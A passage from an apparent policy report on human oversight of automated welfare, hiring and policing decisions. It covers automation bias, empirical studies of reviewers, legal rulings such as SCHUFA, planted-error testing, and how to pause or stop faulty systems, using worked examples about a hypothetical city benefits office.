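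*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice too readily. In the formula, automation bias lowers d and algorithm aversion raises f. A reviewer can have both, for example by trusting the system too much about income and too little about addresses.

Expertise does not prevent automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at all levels of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts, and they made worse choices when given a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve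 an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

The clinicians' results give designers reason to doubt that adding explanations will improve oversight. A caseworker who reads "declared income differs from tax records by 14%" has a reason to believe the system but still doesn't know whether the tax record is correct. The EDPS cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation simple, and other research in which they increased it. A city therefore can't assume that explanations will help its own staff.

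Working conditions also affect how much people rely on automation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, and that people rely less on automation when they have to answer to others for their decisions. *Computer Says No* adds that reducing people's mental load can reduce this bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce this bias. This is plausible, but people at a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison does not show how much training alone would reduce it.

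The paper also concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. Suppose a course teaches the city's caseworkers to distrust the system. They now correct 50% of wrongful freezes instead of 40%, but they also overturn 8% of correct freezes instead of 3%. Wrongful freezes fall from 60 to 50, while wrongly continued payments rise from 12 to 32. The city may accept this trade-off, but it should measure both rates so that it knows the trade-off exists.

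### Professionals advised by a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether professionals can correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

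The researchers had previously asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which measured how well they would do a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to recommend whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

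Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, without AI, with a fair AI or with a generic AI. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also warned those who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning did not stop the generic AI from influencing their choices.

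Yet even when the AI clearly rated one applicant higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although the professionals still absorbed some of the AI's discrimination.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the claim that oversight is insufficient, but it compares people who had an AI with people who had none, and does not test an AI that decides alone. The professionals often departed from the generic AI's strong bias toward men, so they probably discriminated less against women than the AI would have alone.

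The professionals also had little they could use to correct the AI. The researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals could see too, so the professionals had no equivalent of the payslip or the phone call. The stakes were small, since payments averaged about €6 in the hiring task and €4.40 in the lending task.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. If the city tells its caseworkers only to "use your judgement", many will decide the way they think the city wants.

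### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow advice selectively, accepting it more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group. In experiments on predicting teachers' performance, participants received a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about a teacher. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the advice made no significant difference to this.

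This can make a system less fair even when reviewers reduce total errors. In the city, 22 of the 100 wrongful freezes affect the largest minority. Suppose caseworkers correct half of the errors that affect other recipients but only a fifth of those that affect the minority. About 57 wrongful freezes remain, about 18 of them affecting the minority. The minority's share rises from 22% to 31%, although every group has fewer wrongful freezes than it would without review.

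A city that measured only the overall d would miss this. It has to measure d separately for each group, which raises the same problems with small numbers and sensitive data as monitoring the system itself.

### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Staff could change a profile, but they accepted the algorithm's choice in 99.4% of cases.

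Neither an acceptance rate nor a count of overrides shows by itself how well reviewers are doing, but an acceptance rate does set an upper limit on the share of errors they corrected. Staff changed 0.6% of profiles. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, staff corrected at most 12% of the errors, and if 20% were wrong, at most 3%. They reached these limits only if every change corrected an error.

The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The same calculation allows a more favourable interpretation of this figure. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, officers could in theory have corrected all of them. An auditor would need to know what happened in the cases to tell whether they did.

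Polish staff do not seem to have accepted the profiles out of trust. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The EDPS blames heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidance on overrides. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and a course on automation bias would have done little for their staff.

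AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to receive the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting the help they needed.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

A reviewer can also confirm an error with evidence that only appears independent. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo with an image from a shop's camera. Before the arrest, a security contractor had picked Williams out of a set of photos police showed her, but she had watched the video and had not been in the shop during the theft. Williams was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody.

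Facial recognition software selects people who resemble the person in the image. A witness who compares those people with the same image will therefore often agree with the software, even when it is wrong. Evidence of where Williams had been that day would have been a better check. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest people solely because of a match, or solely because of a photo line-up that directly followed one.

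The city's caseworkers could make a similar mistake by checking a recommendation against a fraud database that draws on the same tax records, because the database would not give them independent information.

### Cases in which people improved the results

Some reviewers are better at catching errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them.

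In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could examine the list before searching the database themselves, or ignore it. They then contacted candidates about the job. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

The researchers compared the chance that a woman in the database was selected with the chance for a man. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio of 0.7 means that a woman's chance was 70% of a man's. For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters examined the list, the results were:

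| Group of candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if nobody had reviewed it | 0.710 |
| Those the recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Those they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |
| Everyone they contacted | 0.854 |

Recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the AI's ratio and equality by reviewing the list, and about half of it by also doing their own searches. When recruiters ignored the list and relied only on their own searches, the ratio was 0.813, so the combination produced fairer results than either the AI or the recruiters alone.

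Recruiters in Kaya and Bogers's study chose when to consult the list, partly by how difficult a job seemed and by its industry, rather than having vacancies assigned at random. These vacancies may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected the balance between men and women. The study also measures only that balance, not whether the recruiters chose the right people, so a recruiter could improve the result by contacting unqualified women.

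The Danish recruiters worked under different conditions from the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. They could read whole CVs and add candidates the AI had missed, while the professionals had to choose between two people based on six characteristics. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas the experiment showed gender and nationality, with the AI's grade beside each. No experiment has isolated which of these differences mattered, but an employer can change all of them.

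The city could let a caseworker read the recipient's documents before she sees the system's recommendation. The EDPS suggests that auditors compare this order with the usual one, because a reviewer who has already written down her own judgement is less likely to adopt the system's without thinking. Reviewing in this order takes more time, so the city might start with the 100 recipients who are behind on their rent.

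A second reviewer can also help, depending on how the city combines their judgements. Suppose each reviewer corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of correct freezes, and they make their mistakes independently. If either can continue a payment alone, they leave 36 wrongful freezes in place and wrongly continue about 24 payments. If both must agree to continue a payment, 84 wrongful freezes remain, compared with 60 for a single reviewer.

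### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued from evidence of this kind that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system makes a serious mistake, the agency and the supplier can also blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

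A council might reject a system that wrongly freezes 100 payments a month, but accept it if a caseworker will check every freeze. If the caseworker corrects only a few of the errors, the requirement for human review has helped get the system adopted but has done little to protect recipients.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one for that purpose at all, and it should have evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public, or bodies accountable to it, should then be able to review and reject the justification. Green calls this a shift from human to institutional oversight.

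Walter argues that organisations should rely on human overseers only in cases where those overseers have proved effective at preventing harm. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The suppliers assumed that doctors would notice, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

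Human oversight sometimes works, as it did in Pennsylvania and perhaps at Jobindex. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also acknowledges that human operators have successfully intervened. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't weaken Green's proposal, because an agency whose staff catch errors could present the evidence and go ahead.

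A stronger objection to Green's proposal is that agencies would have to prove the worth of a new system but not of the procedure it replaces. Suppose caseworkers wrongly froze 150 payments a month before the system was introduced. If the system wrongly flags 100 payments a month for freezing and reviewers catch 40 of those errors, 60 payments are still wrongly frozen. That is a large improvement, even though reviewers miss most of the system's errors. The proposal can accommodate this if the agency compares the whole new procedure, including review, with the old one. It becomes harmful if an official rejects the system because reviewers miss 60% of its errors, without making that comparison.

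The evidence is also hard to produce. A small town with 10 freezes a month might need years to measure its reviewers' performance, and results from another office may not apply there. This is a good reason to let towns share tests, but it doesn't justify assuming that their reviewers are effective.

The AI Act only partly meets Green's demands. Some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but Article 14 does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. A provider or deployer can therefore meet much of the Act's wording without answering Green's main question.

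### When a score is the decision

European data protection law gives organisations a reason to care whether human review is genuine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation must also provide safeguards.

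In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

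The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could have asked the bank to explain it, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had the duties that come with making an automated decision.

The ruling matters for the city if its supplier calculates the scores and caseworkers freeze nearly every payment it flags. A court could then treat the score as the decision, even though a caseworker signs each freeze. If the city runs the system itself, the more direct question is whether its own decision is "solely" automated because the caseworkers' review has no substance. In either case, the city would need a law permitting such decisions, because benefit recipients cannot freely consent.

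The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Its test also differs from the review formula because it concerns how much people depend on a score, not how many errors they catch. An excellent reviewer who follows a score 99% of the time may still be drawing on it strongly, even if the score is right 99% of the time. Under the EDPS's cautious rule, deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as though it operated by itself and design the oversight accordingly.

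### From checklists to planted errors

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe tests ranging from checklists to observational studies. An auditor might use a checklist to see whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limits. In an observational study, researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

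Checklists take little effort, and they find missing safeguards. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, gives a more detailed example. It turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into guiding questions for companies that build recruitment tools on another company's AI model. These questions can reveal that the company building the tool lacks information about the model, and without that information the people who use the tool will struggle to oversee it.

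A benefits office could meet every formal requirement for human oversight and still have caseworkers who miss most of the system's errors. Polish job centres could have truthfully reported that staff had the power to override the algorithm. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can later justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how well reviewers catch them. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage. Screeners do not know when one will appear, and they learn immediately from the software whether they found it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar methods for people who oversee automated decisions, partly because reviewers become less vigilant when real errors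 are rare.

Each month, the city could take 10 old files in which an appeal found the freeze wrongful, change the names, and add them to the caseworkers' list. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing them would take a little over three extra hours a month. The software would have to remove the test files before any instruction reached the payment office.

After 10 months, the city would have 100 results. If caseworkers had caught 40 errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 30% and 50%. With only 20 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would be about 19% to 61%, which is too wide to tell whether the reviewers are poor or fairly good.

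The city also needs to plant correct freezes, because planted errors can be used to measure d but not f. Measuring f takes more files. If caseworkers wrongly overturned 12 of 400 correct freezes, f would be 3%, with a likely range of about 1.3% to 4.7%. The national agency's reviewers help only if f is below 2.1%, so this result would not show whether they help. The city can tolerate an f of up to 10%, so the same result would be reassuring.

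The choice of test files can distort the result. Files from successful appeals contain errors that somebody noticed, and these may be easier to spot than other errors. Caseworkers may also recognise test files, or become more alert because the tests make errors more common than usual. The city can reduce these problems by using errors that experts found in random samples and by keeping test files rare.

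To find out how to improve review, the city could randomly assign half of the files to caseworkers who see the recommendation first and the other half to those who see the recipient's documents first. It would then compare d, f and the time per file between the two groups. If seeing the documents first raised d from 40% to 60% and left f unchanged, it would prevent another 20 wrongful freezes a month. The city could decide whether that was worth the extra hours.

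Some failures are harder to plant than a misread payslip because people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. Before the city tests whether a caseworker notices unfair treatment of a group, it has to say which differences between groups it considers unfair.

It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions, and suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. The city could test every caseworker before she starts reviewing and again after each major update. It should also choose a pass mark beforehand, such as catching half of the planted errors, and decide what happens if caseworkers fall short. Otherwise a manager who learns that they caught 30% could declare that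 result acceptable.

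## Overriding, pausing and stopping a system

If caseworkers catch too few planted errors, or the number of freezes jumps, correcting individual files is no longer enough. The city can respond in several ways, from overriding one recommendation to abandoning the system. The stronger responses protect more people, but they cost more and usually need a more senior person to order them.

### Seven interventions

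In the city, the options might look like this:

| Intervention | Who can order it | How fast it acts | Main cost | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | A caseworker | Minutes | About 20 minutes per file | The same error in other files |
| Require approval for a class of cases | Head of benefits | One day | Staff time for every file in the class | Errors the approvers miss |
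| Switch off a function | Head of benefits | One day, if the city has the switch | The work that function did | Errors in other functions |
| Return to an earlier version | Usually the supplier | Days | Any improvements in the new version | Errors the old version also makes |
| Go over to manual work | Head of benefits | Days if staff are ready, otherwise months | Many more caseworkers | Caseworkers' own errors, and a backlog |
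| Suspend the system | Head of benefits or the mayor | One day | Payments to people who are no longer entitled | The cause of the error |
| Withdraw the system | The city council | Months | The money already spent, and a replacement | The need for some way to find overpayments |

None of these repays people whose payments the city has already frozen, so the city has to find and compensate them separately.

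A formal power to intervene isn't always usable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists factors that affect whether intervening is feasible, including how often people need to intervene, how much effort it takes, how serious a delay would be and how much harm a mistaken intervention could do. The overseer's tolerance for risk also matters. A head of benefits who expects blame for every overpayment may leave a faulty system running even though she could suspend it in a minute.

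Switching off one function can remove much of the danger and keep most of the benefit. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend universal credit payments automatically when its fraud detector flagged an account. It later stopped doing so, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. The detector can still flag the wrong people for investigation, but it no longer cuts off their money automatically.

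Returning to an earlier version of the software corrects an error only if that version doesn't contain it. If an update caused the error, the city can go back to last month's software. Going back doesn't help if the law has changed and the software hasn't, because every earlier version has the same fault.

### The cost of delay

The number of people a faulty system harms depends on how long it keeps running:

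People harmed = harmful decisions per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to halt)

Suppose an update makes the city's system wrongly freeze payments in another 2% of its 10,000 monthly cases, which affects 200 more people a month. If the office takes 30 days to detect the problem, 10 to decide what to do and five to halt the freezes, about 300 people wrongly lose a payment over those 45 days, assuming cases are spread evenly. If caseworkers catch 40% of the errors, the number falls to about 180.

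Each day the city saves protects the same number of people, whichever delay it comes from. The city should therefore start with the days that are cheapest to save:

| Delay | Now | People affected | After changes | People affected | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 30 days | 200 | 7 days | 47 | A weekly count of freezes |
| Deciding | 10 days | 67 | 1 day | 7 | A written rule and a named official |
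| Halting | 5 days | 33 | 1 day | 7 | A switch in the city's own hands |
| Total | 45 days | 300 | 9 days | 60 | |

The delay in deciding is the easiest to cut, because the city needs only a meeting to agree on a rule and name someone to apply it. Cutting it would spare about 60 people.

Faster detection would spare the most people, about 153, and in this case it takes little work. In an ordinary week the system would freeze about 117 payments and very rarely more than 149. After the faulty update it would freeze about 163, so a weekly count would probably reveal the problem within seven days. But the count would not reveal an update that replaced 200 correct freezes with 200 wrongful ones. Caseworkers could catch such an update by reading 20 random files a week, which takes just under seven hours. They would find about 12 wrongful freezes instead of the usual four.

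If the city sends out all its freezes in one monthly list, each faulty list harms 200 people at once. A 45-day delay would let through one or two faulty lists, affecting 200 or 400 people. Deciding the day before the next list goes out, rather than the day after, would spare 200 people.

### Australia's cancelled payments

A long delay in deciding occurred in Australia. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated scheme that penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

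Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. But nobody changed the software, and when an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment automatically.

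The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found these cancellations unlawful. It also gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The law changes |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers notice the problem while advising DEWR on something else |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
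| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. If these were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after DEWR first learned of the problem, including about 130 after it had the draft advice. The actual pace may have varied, but the halt itself could not have saved many people, and most of the avoidable harm came from DEWR waiting for certainty.

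An argument for waiting is that a department that stops enforcing a law whenever a lawyer has doubts would often stop without good reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not say that DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but it thought DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice.

Pausing earlier would also have risked less harm. A needless pause would have let some people keep payments they could lawfully have lost, whereas an unlawful cancellation took four weeks' income from someone who probably had few savings. DEWR had to give much of the money back. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, about two-thirds of those affected, and 604 had received an average of about A$1,445 each.

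The pause did not cover a different provision, under which another 45 people lost their payments. DEWR did not pause that provision until 24 September 2024. A city that switches off one function should therefore check whether another can cause the same harm. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning at least one job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR did not contact the affected people to begin compensation until June 2025, and it expected those with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this unfair because people had to find records up to three years old to correct the government's mistake.

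DEWR was quicker to pause another type of decision. On 5 July 2025 it stopped suspending or cancelling payments to people who refused suitable work. DEWR's *Payment suspension and cancellation decisions for work refusal failures* describes the pause as a precaution while the department made sure the decisions were lawful. People could still lose their payments for other failures during the pause.

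### Sweden's fraud model

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, stopped using a risk-scoring system and had no plan to bring it back. The system scored benefit applicants, and a high enough score triggered an investigation. In November 2024, journalists reported that it wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes.

The Swedish data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the system before the inspection ended. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it stopped to assess whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to restart because employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

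The agency was able to withdraw the system because it had another way to check claims. But the withdrawal also led the data protection authority to close its inspection, because the system was no longer in use and its risks had ceased. Closing the case did nothing for people the system had wrongly flagged in earlier years, so an operator that stops a system should keep the records those people may need.

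### Harm that a stop cannot undo

Stopping a system faster reduces the number of people harmed but does not restore a home that a family has already lost. If one household loses its home for every 100 wrongful freezes, about three households would lose their homes to the 300 freezes. Even if the city cut the total delay to nine days, the chance that at least one household lost its home would still be 45%.

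Irreversible harm therefore calls for a check before a decision takes effect. Besides having a caseworker review each case, the city can make every freeze wait for two weeks. Recipients can use that time to object, and the office can use it to notice that something is wrong with the whole list. The calculation then becomes:

People harmed = harmful decisions per day × (total delay − waiting period)

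If the total delay is shorter than the waiting period, the city wrongly freezes no payments, provided that stopping the update also cancels the freezes still waiting to take effect. With a 14-day wait, a city that takes nine days to stop the faulty update would freeze none, while one that takes 45 days would still wrongly freeze about 207.

Waiting costs money because most of the freezes are correct. If the average payment is €900 a month, two more weeks of payments to the 400 people who are no longer entitled would cost €168,000 a month, although the city might recover some of it. The city could instead apply the wait only to the 100 recipients who are behind on their rent. About 80 of them are not entitled, so the cost would fall to about €34,000 a month. This seems a reasonable price for protecting the people most likely to lose their homes.

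### A safe state for people's rights

The safe state for a system that affects people's rights is one in which people keep what they are entitled to until somebody makes a proper decision. For the city's current recipients, that means payments continue.

Continuing as before is not always safe when a system stops. A new applicant is not yet receiving payments, so if the system that assesses applications stops, she may have no money for food. The city would need to pay her provisionally or decide her case by hand within a few days. A child protection hotline can't leave reports unanswered either, because some of the children are in danger. The operator has to define the safe state separately for each group of people who depend on the system.

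Continuing to pay everyone also becomes more expensive each month. If 400 more people lose their entitlement every month and nobody freezes their payments, the city overpays €360,000 in the first month and a total of €2.16 million by the end of the third. Automatic payment can protect people for a few weeks, but after that the city needs caseworkers who can decide cases without the system.

Checking all 10,000 files by hand would take about 3,333 hours a month, the workload of 20 full-time caseworkers. Three caseworkers could check 1,500 files a month, so the city might start with recipients whose declared income differs most from their tax records. The caseworkers would miss some overpayments, but the city could stop using the faulty system without ending all checks.

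The staff also have to know how to do the work. Garbutt-Young reports in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that the secretary of Australia's DEWR told a Senate committee that restarting its scheme would take longer, partly because human decision-makers needed training. A city could have the same problem after a few years of automation, because experienced caseworkers retire and their successors may have seen only files that the system had already flagged.

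The city can preserve the skill by having caseworkers decide 200 random files each month without seeing the system's output. This would take about 67 hours. It would also reveal some errors in cases where the system recommends continuing payments.

### When the supplier holds the switch

A city may have the legal authority to stop its system but no technical way to do it. If the software runs on the supplier's computers, the head of benefits may have to ask the supplier to stop it and wait. The supplier might be closed for the weekend, or it might dispute that there is an error, since admitting one could make it liable. In the example above, a five-day wait would add about 33 people to the total.

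The contract can require the supplier to act within hours, but that will not help if the supplier has gone bankrupt or its network is down. The city would be safer controlling the link between the system and the payment office, because it could then block every freeze without the supplier, even while the software was still running. It would still need the supplier to repair the error or restore an earlier version, so the contract should also require the supplier to keep at least one earlier version ready.

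The city should also look for contract terms that make it expensive to stop the system. If the city has to pay the supplier for every case it expected to process, even after the system is stopped, a manager has a financial reason to delay stopping it.

### Intervention without a full stop

Managers may hesitate to stop a system because restarting it is slow and expensive. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that this reluctance leads people to let a bad process continue or to find unofficial ways around it. He proposes that designers let people correct a process temporarily while the system remains active in the background, a property he calls intervenability.

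Herrmann distinguishes an intervention from a permanent change to the system, which he calls reconfiguration. An office coffee machine might let someone add more water to one cup without changing the setting for the next person. If nearly everyone adds more water, the office should change the setting.

He describes six levels of intervention, ordered by the mental effort they require. In the city they might look like this:

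| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Reject an output for now | Reject a freeze until the recipient's new payslip arrives |
| 2. Change one decision | Continue the payment |
| 3. Change the data or rules for one case | Enter the correct wages and run the case again |
| 4. Change the settings to see what happens | Raise the threshold and see whether the system still recommends a freeze |
| 5. Change the rules for a type of future case | Hold all freezes for warehouse workers for four weeks |
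| 6. Change several connected cases or processes | Hold a family's freeze and the collection of its debts together |

The main advantage of a limited intervention is its lower cost. Suppose the office suspects that the faulty update misreads irregular wages. Suspending all freezes would cost €360,000 a month in payments to people who are no longer entitled. If only 60 of those people have irregular wages, suspending the freezes for that group alone would cost €54,000. A manager who is only 20% sure there is an error could defend the limited suspension much more easily, so she would probably act sooner.

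A limited intervention, though, requires someone to know roughly where the error is. If the office sees 200 extra freezes and doesn't know why, it can't tell which group to protect. A plain stop works without a diagnosis and is simpler to use under pressure. If the city can cut the link to the payment office, the stop also works when the software no longer accepts instructions.

Automatic resumption is a bigger problem. Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an emergency brake assistant because it sometimes brakes needlessly near motorway entrances. Some forget to switch it back on, which increases the risk of a crash. An intervention button would pause the assistant and reactivate it after a set time. This makes sense for a system that protects people while it is on, but the city's system can harm them. If a four-week hold expires before anyone has fixed the error, the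 wrongful freezes start again. A hold on this kind of system should therefore last until a named official ends it.

Temporary corrections can also hide a lasting fault. Caseworkers might correct the same misread wages every month without the supplier finding out. Herrmann says the system should record each intervention and the reason for it, and that frequent, similar interventions should lead to a permanent change. He also wants managers to encourage staff to intervene and back them when they do.

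Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea empirically. He derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and he knows of no complete interface of this kind. Experiments are hard to design because such interventions respond to rare, unexpected problems. The case for limited interventions is plausible but not strong enough to justify leaving out the stop button. The city should have both, and use the stop button when it does not understand the error or when the harm would be irreversible.

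### Deciding in advance when to stop

A manager who has to decide during a crisis has reasons to wait. She may have recommended the system herself, and she can always ask for more evidence. The city can make the decision easier by agreeing on criteria before the system goes into use, for example:

- If the system freezes more than 149 payments in a week, the office holds them until caseworkers have read 20 of the files.
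- If the system has read the wrong year's tax records, the office holds all freezes.
- If caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors, a second caseworker also reviews every freeze for people who are behind on their rent.
- If a lawyer advises in writing, even in a draft, that a type of decision is probably unlawful, the city stops making those decisions within two working days.

The last criterion is there because no statistical alarm would have caught the Australian error. The software worked as it always had, so the number of cancellations did not reflect the change in the law.

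The city should name the official who applies each criterion and a deputy to cover absences. If neither responds within a day, the hold should take effect automatically. Fixed criteria will miss some problems, so staff should still be able to stop the system on their own judgement. An official who decides not to stop the system after it meets a criterion should have to give written reasons.

The office also needs to rehearse. Twice a year it could plant a fault in a copy of the system on a Friday afternoon, when the head of benefits is away, and measure how long staff take to notice it and block the freezes. It should check that the copy still produces the next round of payments and no longer generates warning letters. Caseworkers could then decide 100 files without the system, which would take about 33 hours. A rehearsal might reveal problems before a real failure, such as only one person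 knowing the password for the payment link.

### Restarting

Restarting a system too early can repeat the harm, and a repair can introduce new errors. In Australia, the fixes for two earlier software errors caused a third, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 job seekers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the cancellations resume only when DEWR was satisfied that it had corrected the errors and that its policies, processes and systems would ensure lawful decisions.

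DEWR chose to restart the scheme in stages. It resumed two types of decision on 26 October 2026 and expected to resume the rest in early 2027. One of the two types cancels payments to people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year before the pause, and questions whether the agencies have enough staff to handle the extra calls. At that volume, a 1% error rate would affect about 15 people a week.

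The city could restart the system for 1,000 of its 10,000 recipients. The faulty update would then wrongly freeze about 20 payments a month instead of 200. The weekly count would be too small to reveal the error reliably, but caseworkers could read the file behind every freeze in about 23 hours a month. The city could introduce every later update the same way.

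## Intervention by affected people, courts and regulators

The Australian department and the Swedish agency eventually stopped their own systems. Other operators keep going, often because they believe they are acting lawfully. Someone outside the organisation then has to intervene, and the first to notice a problem is usually the person whose payment has stopped.

### What an affected person can demand

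Suppose the city's system misreads a recipient's overtime and the city freezes her payment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on explicit consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and have a person at the organisation intervene.

The city's freezes would have to rest on a law instead, and that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect her. A recital in the GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among these measures, but recitals are not binding on their own. She therefore has a clearer right to a human reviewer when a bank makes the decision than when the city does.

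Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a caseworker has really examined the person's file, although after the SCHUFA ruling it can still apply when a score in effect settles the matter. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and must consider any new information the person provides. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* therefore goes slightly too far in saying that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review, but the guidelines set no minimum time for a review and no test of whether reviewers catch errors.

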